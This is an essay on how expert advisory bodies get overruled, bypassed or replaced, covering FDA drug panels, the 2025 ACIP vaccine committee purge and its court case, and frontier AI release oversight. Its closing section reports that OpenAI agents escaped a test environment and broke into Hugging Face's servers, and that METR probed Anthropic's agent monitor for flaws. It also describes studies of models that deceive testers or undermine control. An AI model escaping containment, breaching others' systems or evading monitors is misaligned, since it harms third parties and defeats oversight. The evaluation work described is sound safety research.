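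The FDA answered its advisers in detail in a "response and rebuttal" section of its medical review of aducanumab, and Daval and colleagues recommended that section as a model in 2022. In a 3D Communications survey of more than 400 committee members, 94 percent said the FDA should have a process for explaining decisions that go against a committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*.

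In 2021, a majority of members surveyed by the same firm wanted more than an explanation, saying that a sufficiently large negative vote should block approval. That would give committees a veto, but the FDA could avoid it by not holding a meeting, as long as the agency decides when to convene them.

Aducanumab sold very poorly. Biogen charged about $56,000 a year, then halved the price. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most Americans over 65, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness, but ending the trial left open whether aducanumab helps patients.

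The FDA's reasoning about plaques looks better now than it did in 2021. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears them, slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months in a trial of about 1,800 people. The committee backed it 6–0 in June 2023, and the FDA gave it full approval a month later. This supports using plaques as a surrogate, at least for some drugs, but the FDA should still have asked the committee about them.

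### Eteplirsen, 2016

In April 2016 the same committee considered eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. This time the FDA did ask about accelerated approval. The committee voted 8–5 against it, and 7–3 against full approval with three abstentions, according to BioWorld. The main trial had only 12 patients. The surrogate was dystrophin, a muscle protein that people with the disease lack. In later data from another 12 patients, the drug raised dystrophin from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of the normal level.

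The agency's scientific reviewers opposed approval as well. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, overruled both the reviewers and the committee. The commissioner let her decision stand, and eteplirsen received accelerated approval in September. The aducanumab case differed because the clinical reviewers had supported the drug that the committee opposed.

There was a case for approving the drug. The boys had no comparable treatment, and many of their families were willing to accept the risk that it was ineffective. How much risk a dying patient should be allowed to take is only partly a scientific question, so an accountable official may reasonably answer it differently from a panel of neurologists. But accelerated approval requires a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and the committee and the reviewers had the stronger argument on that narrower question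 because the increase in dystrophin was tiny.

### New drugs that no committee reviewed

Most new drugs now reach the market without a committee meeting. The *Health Affairs* study found that committees had reviewed 114 (24 percent) of the 482 new drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021. Carome reports that the share rose from 55 percent in 2010 to a peak of 59 percent in 2011, and was down to 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021. Some accounts measure the decline from 2010 and others from the 2011 peak.

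These percentages cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they leave out cases in which a committee helped to stop a drug. But Daval and colleagues found that the number of human drug committee meetings also fell, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021.

The FDA may legally approve a drug without first referring it to a committee, but if the drug has a new active ingredient, Congress requires the agency to write a summary of its reasons for not doing so. Those reasons tend to be broad, according to Craven's account of the *Health Affairs* study, and the study questioned whether the FDA has stable criteria at all.

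The decline could have innocent causes, since meetings take a lot of staff time and many new drugs raise no question that outsiders need to debate. The pandemic also disrupted the agency's work in 2020 and 2021, although Daval and colleagues note that the FDA could easily hold meetings online. Officials may also be avoiding meetings that might embarrass them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets the 2023 study this way, suggesting that the FDA uses committees to make decisions look legitimate but avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The counts are consistent with both this interpretation and an effort to save time, and they contain no evidence of motive.

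Carome, writing for Public Citizen, wants Congress to require the FDA to convene advisory committees much more often. Daval and colleagues proposed that the agency publish its criteria for referring drugs to these committees. Publishing the criteria would be the better first step, because outsiders could then check whether the FDA was skipping difficult cases. A broad mandate would use up advisers' time on drugs nobody disputes.

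### The expert panels of 2025

In 2025, the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, began replacing some committee meetings with ad hoc expert panels. He called the traditional committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive", and described the new panels as more spontaneous but still robust.

One 12-member panel recommended that the FDA remove the boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, from hormone therapy for menopause. The agency had added them after the Women's Health Initiative trial of estrogen plus progestin ended early, in 2002. In November 2025, several months after the panel met, health officials announced that the FDA would remove the warnings. Zuckerman (2025) writes in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* that the FDA would traditionally have put such a change to an advisory committee.

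Zuckerman, who runs a health research nonprofit and has taken part in hundreds of committee meetings, said that a committee meeting usually takes about eight hours and an expert panel about two. In Zuckerman's account, panel members each speak for a few minutes and answer easy questions from the commissioner or another official, with no published analysis of the evidence and no time for public comment. Zuckerman also said that nobody on the hormone panel challenged speakers who relied on outdated, very small or very short studies, or on research in rodents.

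Makary's complaints about ordinary committees have some basis. Committee members have conflicts of interest. Zuckerman adds that some seem not to have read the documents, and that the FDA sometimes appears to have picked members to get a particular result. One member told a meeting, "I certainly would not want my mother to take it", and then voted for the product.

The new format doesn't fix these faults, though. Panelists can have financial ties too, and Zuckerman points out that researchers among them may hope to win federal grants by pleasing health officials. A two-hour meeting saves money by leaving out the written evidence and the opposing side.

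Changing the hormone labels may still have been at least partly right. Menopause specialists had argued for years that the warning made little sense for low-dose vaginal estrogen, because very little of it reaches the bloodstream. An advisory committee could have considered that product separately from hormone pills, with FDA staff presenting the evidence on each. The FDA instead used a hand-picked panel, so it heard from outsiders but bypassed its advisory committees.

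### The peptide votes of July 2026

The FDA took a different approach to peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of better sleep, faster healing or weight loss. It convened a regular advisory committee, but one with many new members.

The dispute concerned compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to fill individual prescriptions. They do not need FDA approval for each mixture, but they may use only certain ingredients, including those on the agency's 503A bulks list. In 2023 the FDA effectively barred them from using more than a dozen peptides because of possible safety risks. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a self-described "big fan" of peptides, wanted to make them easier to get.

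For compounded drugs, the law gives officials less freedom to skip the advisers. Section 503A requires the health secretary to "convene and consult an advisory committee on compounding" before issuing regulations, unless there is an urgent public health need, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pep(tide) Rally!* explains. During the Biden administration, the same committee advised against several other peptides, according to Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026).

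By the spring of 2026, the committee listed only four members (Frier Levitt, *FDA to Remove 12 Popular Peptides*), so new appointees could easily outnumber the old ones. These panels usually consist of academics and researchers, but *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that many of those who voted in July worked for or advised companies that could promote or sell peptides.

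FDA staff opposed adding any of the seven peptides under review to the compounding list. For BPC-157, proposed as a treatment for the bowel disease ulcerative colitis, the only trial they could find, reported in a conference abstract, gave it to 46 people by enema rather than injection. For KPV, proposed for wounds and inflammation, they found no human studies. The advisory committee backed both on 23 July, and by the end of the next day it had backed six of the seven, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*. AJMC (2026) noted that this committee had rarely, if ever, voted against the staff's written recommendation before.

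Supporters argued that people were already buying peptides from unregulated suppliers and would be safer with a licensed pharmacy and a prescription. An executive of the telehealth company Hims & Hers told the committee about a photograph of a Queens corner shop selling peptides. Supporters mostly did not claim that the evidence was good. Elizabeth Rebello, a committee member from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, objected that the panel was responding to "market-induced demand" instead of solid science.

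The safety argument is serious because a contaminated vial can hurt someone whether or not the peptide works. But its strength depends on how many existing users would switch to pharmacies and how many new people would start injecting peptides once doctors and telehealth companies could offer them. If new users greatly outnumbered those who switched, total harm could rise even though each vial was cleaner. The argument also isn't evidence that a peptide works, and effectiveness is one of the criteria for the list.

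The vote alone did not legalize anything. To add a peptide to the list, the FDA must propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version, which can take years. Without waiting for that process, the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, published a policy on 28 October of not acting against licensed pharmacists who dispense certain peptides (Semuels, 2026, *The Peptide Rush Has Begun*). The policy covers six peptides, applies to licensed physicians and federal facilities as well as pharmacies, and sets conditions they must meet, according to RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking*.

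A study comparing votes with decisions would probably record this episode as agreement between the government and its advisers. The FDA's own scientists disagreed, and the health secretary had favored wider access before the committee met.

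## The overruling and replacement of US vaccine advisers since 2021

A year before the peptide votes, Kennedy dismissed every member of the advisory committee that recommends which vaccines Americans should get, and named the first replacements two days later. The Biden administration had overruled that committee in 2021 and then made several vaccine decisions without convening the FDA's own advisers.

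### Advice with legal effect

The Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) advises the FDA on whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to license. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get a licensed vaccine, and at what age. ACIP's members vote in public, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt their recommendations.

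An ACIP recommendation can oblige others to pay for a vaccine, whereas a VRBPAC vote creates no rights for patients. Murphy (2026), *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a Boston federal judge's ruling, lists the laws that name ACIP. Under these laws, private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to the patient, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) must cover them for adults, and veterans' benefits follow its adult schedule. The Vaccines for Children program buys vaccines for children whose families might not be able to afford them, and ACIP has had the authority to decide what the program covers since 1993, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Many states also refer to ACIP in their own rules, such as those on which vaccines pharmacists may give.

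The government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) stresses that ACIP recommendations affect coverage only once the CDC director has adopted them. Directors have nearly always adopted them, and Defend Public Health's *Amicus Brief* (2026) gives this as one reason states and medical organizations built their own systems around the committee.

### The booster dispute of 2021

On 18 August 2021 the Biden administration announced that it would offer COVID-19 boosters to all adults from the week of 20 September, provided the FDA and CDC agreed. Neither agency's advisers had yet considered the question. Two senior FDA vaccine officials, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, said they would leave the agency and co-wrote an article in *The Lancet* arguing that most people did not yet need a booster. VRBPAC met on 17 September to discuss Pfizer's application, and ACIP voted six days later.

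| Committee | Who would get a Pfizer booster | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRBPAC | Everyone aged 16 and over | 2 | 16 |
| VRBPAC | People 65 and over or at high risk of severe illness | 18 | 0 |
| ACIP | People 65 and over and residents of long-term care | 15 | 0 |
| ACIP | People aged 50–64 with certain medical conditions | 13 | 2 |
| ACIP | People aged 18–49 with such conditions, after weighing their own risks | 9 | 6 |
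| ACIP | People aged 18–64 exposed through their job or institution | 6 | 9 |

Supporters of boosters for everyone pointed to Israel, where protection against infection had faded within months and a third dose seemed to restore it. Opponents answered that two doses still kept most younger people out of the hospital. Pfizer's main booster trial had only about 300 participants, none of them under 18. The vaccine occasionally caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men after the second dose, and nobody knew how often a third dose would cause it.

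The FDA followed VRBPAC's advice on age but also authorized boosters for people at high risk of exposure at work, which committee members had supported in an informal poll. Most ACIP members opposed including that group. Some thought the definition was so loose that nearly any working adult could claim to fit it, and young, healthy workers stood to gain little added protection against severe illness. Others wanted boosters to keep nurses from missing work while hospitals were short of staff.

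Shortly after midnight on 24 September, the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, accepted ACIP's three favorable votes and also recommended boosters for the exposed workers. She said that in a pandemic the agency had to act even when the data were uncertain. Her recommendation for the workers overrode ACIP but agreed with the FDA and the members of VRBPAC. Keeping hospitals staffed is also partly a policy question, on which a panel of vaccine experts has no special authority.

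The FDA's next steps are harder to defend. On 19 November it authorized boosters for all adults without convening VRBPAC, saying that the requests raised no questions that would benefit from more discussion. ACIP met the same day and agreed 11–0. On 9 December the FDA added 16- and 17-year-olds, and the CDC recommended those boosters without an ACIP vote. Within three months of VRBPAC's 16–2 vote, everyone in the group for which it had rejected boosters could get one, and the FDA had not asked the committee to reconsider.

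New evidence had appeared by then, including a Pfizer trial of about 10,000 people in which boosters cut symptomatic infections by about 95 percent. This evidence did much more to resolve doubts about effectiveness than doubts about myocarditis in teenage boys. The Omicron variant then made boosters more valuable. CDC researchers reported in January 2022 that two doses were 57 percent effective against hospitalization with Omicron after six months, and three doses were 90 percent effective. But those figures were for adults of all ages, so they are weak evidence about healthy young workers. The committees had also voted in September, before anyone knew of Omicron.

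In 2022 the FDA authorized second boosters, and later boosters adapted to Omicron, without a VRBPAC vote on either authorization. Under the next administration, it bypassed the committee to restrict access to vaccines. On 20 May 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary and vaccine chief Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that companies would generally need new placebo trials before the FDA approved COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. VRBPAC met two days later, but the FDA asked it only which strain the next vaccines should target.

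### The removal of June 2025

Kennedy also made his first large change to vaccine advice without consulting ACIP. On 27 May 2025, he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On 9 June, he removed all 17 of the committee's members.

Kennedy wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that day that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued ACIP and that it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. His department said the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of whom took their seats in 2024, so the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 without removals. Senator Bill Cassidy said Kennedy had promised during his confirmation to maintain the committee without changes.

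The complaint about conflicts of interest had been fair in the past. A House investigation in 2000 found that four of the eight members who had voted on guidelines for a rotavirus vaccine had financial ties to companies developing rival versions. In 2009 the health department's inspector general reported that in 2007 the CDC had overlooked or failed to resolve potential conflicts for 64 percent of the outside advisers across all its committees. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members with disclosed conflicts had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. These figures rely on members' own disclosures, so the true rate may have been higher, but Kennedy offered no evidence that it was high among the members he dismissed.

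The charge that ACIP is a "rubber stamp" is weaker still. ACIP withdrew its recommendation for the first rotavirus vaccine in 1999, after doctors linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction. In 2021, it went against both the FDA and the White House by voting not to recommend COVID-19 boosters for workers at high risk of exposure.

Murphy found that choosing an ACIP member used to take about two years. The CDC sought candidates widely, collected letters of recommendation and conflict forms, and had a steering committee review the applicants. Kennedy had taken office only in February, so his first appointments took under four months by the most generous estimate. The department published no call for nominations and ignored the committee's year-round application process. Further appointments followed in September 2025 and in January and February 2026.

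The new members included well-known critics of COVID-19 vaccines. Reuters reported that two of them, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. A reform meant to end financial conflicts would also have had to cover such income.

Kennedy also removed medical societies, which he called "special interest groups", from the working groups that review studies and draft recommendations for ACIP. The societies had no vote but had supplied expertise that the new members often lacked.

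### New votes and a new schedule

The new committee changed several recommendations within six months:

- In June 2025 it recommended against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that few American doses still contained.
- In September it replaced the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with "shared clinical decision-making", under which patients or parents decide after talking to a doctor or other health worker. It also advised against the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shot for children under four, who can get the chickenpox vaccine separately.
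- In December it voted 8–3 to end the routine hepatitis B shot at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

A serious argument for the hepatitis B vote was that babies whose mothers test negative face little immediate risk, and several European countries don't vaccinate them at birth. The case for the shot at birth is that it protects babies whose mothers' tests were wrong or missing, and those later exposed to the virus by someone else in the household.

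The CDC adopted these votes, but its director could have refused. Susan Monarez, who was director for less than a month, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Kennedy had fired her for refusing to promise in advance to approve ACIP's recommendations. Kennedy denied demanding that promise. His deputy at the health department, Jim O'Neill, became the CDC's acting director.

In January 2026 the department bypassed the committee Kennedy had chosen. President Trump had asked the department to bring the childhood schedule closer to those of other rich countries. On 5 January O'Neill cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, on the advice of the heads of NIH, the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare. Most of the others, including those against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, were left to individual decisions, recommended only for high-risk groups, or both.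 The department said insurers would still cover all of them.

### *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over the COVID-19 order. They later expanded the suit to challenge the new committee, three of its votes and the January schedule. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the schedule, the appointments of 13 of the 15 members, and every vote the new committee had taken. The ruling is preliminary, so Murphy decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

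The government argued that the health secretary's general power to advise states let the CDC set the vaccine schedule without ACIP. Judge Murphy asked whether a court could then review a CDC recommendation that people catch measles, and the government's lawyer said no. Murphy rejected the government's argument because Congress had tied insurance coverage to ACIP's recommendations, a provision that would have no purpose if the CDC director could set the schedule alone. He also found that the CDC had dropped a decades-old practice without explaining why.

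Murphy required the CDC to at least consider ACIP's advice, but did not decide whether the director may then reject it. The ruling therefore does not clearly call into question Walensky's 2021 override, which followed a committee vote. The judge also did not suspend Kennedy's May 2025 COVID-19 order, because it was unclear whether the order was a final decision and, if so, whether later changes had replaced it.

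Judge Murphy assessed ACIP's membership under the rule that advisory committees must be "fairly balanced". The committee's charter calls for members who know about vaccines or immunization, but even on a generous reading only six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. That count assumes that the two newest members, appointed too late for the plaintiffs' motion, had such experience. The other nine included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a professor of operations management. Murphy acknowledged that many were experts in their own fields.

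A critic could object that a judge is poorly placed to decide who counts as a vaccine expert. Judge Murphy decided that Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist who has studied tuberculosis and other infections for more than two decades, did not qualify, but a reasonable official might have thought Stein useful to the committee. The evidence about the selection process is stronger because it does not depend on judging individual careers.

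The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes. It argued that the judge should have removed no more members than necessary to balance the panel. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, some appeals judges also seemed doubtful about the suspension. Chief Judge David Barron said that the order did not explain what authorized it, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*.

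The appeal could also settle whether anyone can enforce the balance rule. The government's *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) points out that the court might find that the medical groups had no right to sue over the appointments, or that appointments are not the kind of final decision that courts review. In 2020, the same appeals court held in a case against the Environmental Protection Agency that judges can review whether a committee is fairly balanced. But in 2008, the Ninth Circuit appeals court refused to judge the balance of a trade committee because it found the law too vague to apply.

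### The committee and its substitutes in late 2026

Murphy's order left two ACIP members in place, and the committee has not met since. The administration says the committee lacks a quorum and that any new appointments would probably need the court's approval. The government is partly responsible for the length of the gap, because it waited six weeks to appeal and another six to ask for a faster hearing, according to the dates in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*.

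In June 2026 a new charter narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. This time the health department is openly accepting nominations for new members, until 31 December 2026. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in August recommending fewer vaccines for most children. The order may well persuade some parents, but if Murphy read the coverage laws correctly, it cannot by itself change what insurers must pay for.

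States and medical societies now publish their own vaccine advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics issued its own childhood schedule in August 2025. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to make joint recommendations, and several northeastern states did the same. California also changed its law to use ACIP's recommendations as of 1 January 2025 as a baseline, which its health department can update. Kennedy called the academy's recommendations "corporate-friendly" when they appeared, and the academy accepts donations from vaccine makers.

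These bodies can advise doctors, but they cannot add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children program. Walensky said at a 2026 medical conference that the gap had left the country without a federal decision on questions such as whether to give babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during an outbreak. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", IDSA Reporter writes.

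### What each way of defeating advice leaves intact

Reconstitution, in which an authority replaces the members of its advisory body, changes the advice on every later decision, whereas an override or bypass sets aside the advice on only one.

| | Override | Bypass | Reconstitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Exposed workers, September 2021 | Childhood schedule, January 2026 | ACIP, June 2025 |
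| Do the members keep their seats? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do advisers consider the decision? | Yes | No | Yes, after the authority has replaced them |
| Can the public see a disagreement? | Yes | Only if advisers speak up on their own | Rarely, because the new members tend to agree |

After Walensky overrode the committee, anyone could compare its 6–9 vote with her statement, and the same members went on to vote on later questions. When officials bypass the committee, there is no vote to compare with their decision. Votes resume once the members are replaced, but the results can mislead. As with the peptide votes, simply counting how often votes and decisions matched would show nearly perfect agreement in the autumn of 2025.

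ACIP's legal effect also gives health secretaries a reason to control it. They can ignore a purely advisory panel when they disagree with it, but the law ties what insurers must cover to ACIP's recommendations, so a secretary who wants to change that coverage has a reason to control the committee.

Kennedy's best argument for removing the members was that voters had elected a new government, but appointees of the old one would have held a majority until 2028. But the CDC director could already decline to adopt a recommendation, give reasons and take responsibility for the result. Doing so would have let the new government change policy while leaving the experts' view on the record.

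### Which safeguards would have helped

ACIP's members already had fixed terms of up to four years. The terms did not protect them from removal, because whoever appoints the members of a federal advisory committee can remove them at any time unless another rule limits that power. FDA regulations limit it for VRBPAC, whose members the commissioner can remove early only for good cause.

A similar rule for ACIP would probably have prevented a mass dismissal, because Kennedy would have had to show cause against each of the 17 members. At the 5 percent rate of disclosed conflicts that Kanter and colleagues found, about one of them would have had a conflict. But an agency can amend its own regulations, so lasting protection would have to come from Congress.

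A statute protecting advisers from removal might not survive in court either. In June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the Supreme Court upheld 6–3 the health secretary's appointment of members of the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations also oblige insurers to pay. It did so largely because the secretary can remove members at will and block their recommendations. The more legal force a committee's advice has, the harder it may therefore be for Congress to protect its members from removal. A law protecting advisers whose votes are not binding would be more likely to survive in court.

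If an outside body had controlled appointments, Kennedy could not have chosen the replacements on his own. The National Academies, for instance, could have supplied a list from which the secretary had to pick. He could still have left the seats empty, and the past nine months show that an empty committee blocks new recommendations too. An outside body might also choose people who all think alike, which would make the charge that the committee is a rubber stamp more plausible.

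The balance rule is the only one of these safeguards that anyone has tested against the replacement of a committee's members. A legal challenge based on it revealed how the department had chosen the new members and undid their votes, but this took nine months from the dismissals. The plaintiffs challenged the new committee in November 2025, five months after the dismissals, and won a ruling four months later. The old members did not return, because Murphy ruled on the appointments, not the dismissals. The government can also loosen the standards the rule depends on. In December 2025, the administration dropped a federal regulatory requirement that committees have a written plan for balanced membership.

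None of these four safeguards would have prevented Walensky's override or the decisions made without VRBPAC, because the members kept their seats in those cases. A duty to consult the committee does protect against a bypass. The January schedule was blocked because Congress had written ACIP into the coverage laws and because agencies must explain why they abandon a settled practice. No law required the FDA to consult VRBPAC before it authorized boosters for all adults in November 2021, so the agency needed only one sentence in a press release to explain why it had not.

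## How frontier model releases are reviewed now

No law in the United States requires an AI developer to consult outsiders before it releases a frontier model, so a developer that expects unwelcome advice can avoid it by not asking. The companies' safety frameworks also let them decide whether to consult outsiders. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it uses them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

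The people who review frontier models include members of bodies inside the companies, outside assessors and government staff. They differ in who appoints them, what they see, what they can publish and whether they can delay a release. With one exception, inside OpenAI, they can only advise the developer, which decides whether to release the model.

### Oversight bodies inside OpenAI and Anthropic

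At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model's test results and advises management on whether the safeguards are good enough. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, ranks above this group. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that this committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

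The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Under the terms they negotiated, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, a power no monitoring board has over a trial.

The committee is much less independent than a monitoring board, however. OpenAI now consists of a company and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the foundation's board, but when OpenAI restructured, three of the committee's four members (Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman) also sat on the company's board. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could attend the company board's meetings only as an observer. Most of the people who could halt a release were therefore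 also responsible for the business that would lose money from the delay, and the FDA would not regard a board like that as independent of the sponsor.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether management always resolves the committee's objections or the committee never raises any.

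Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, works less directly. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow to a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. A large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

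The Trust has no power over a particular release. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to go ahead with a model that might have reached a dangerous threshold. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust. Trustees who disagreed could replace directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, but the model would probably be on sale long before that happened.

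### METR at Anthropic

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, by sending them questions and tasks. They could learn what a model could do, but not how the company was using it internally or what worried the company's staff. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and employees.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That review covered the risks of AI agents working inside the companies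 and was not tied to any release.

A security failure that OpenAI revealed in July made such access more urgent. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

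In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, although a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove its examiners.

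METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The terms of this review were looser and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR freely stated its main conclusions, including an estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help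 competitors move faster.

Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgment, much as a sponsor has to trust a monitoring board that recommends continuing a trial without sharing the interim results. But those results stay secret only until the trial ends, while Anthropic's secrecy is at least partly for commercial reasons and has no obvious end date.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic periodically publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated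 progress. The filing did not fully concede METR's point, because Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

By then, almost four months had passed since the date the review referred to. A review this late can correct the company's account of a model and may influence its later decisions, but it can't affect a release that has already happened.

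Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

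Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator. It makes money by helping companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to large customers. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it would still lose business if it reported that the models were unsafe. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a current business relationship like this would keep someone off a monitoring board.

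### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The agreements differ considerably in their terms, and none grants the access Altman had promised.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest project whose staffing is public, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

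Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, though Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

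METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organization, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will help monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because although Goodfire may find serious problems, its work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

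OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. A similar rule for Transluce covers intellectual property and other non-public information. Both assessors may tell the public if redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also request delays in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had already published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before a report comes out. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. No assessor, however, can delay the release of an OpenAI model.

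Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which includes every model before its release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could warn OpenAI but not the public.

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and could then halt the release. This is the only one of these arrangements in which an outside assessor's warning reaches people who can stop a release against management's wishes, and it depends on directors who may also sit on the company's board.

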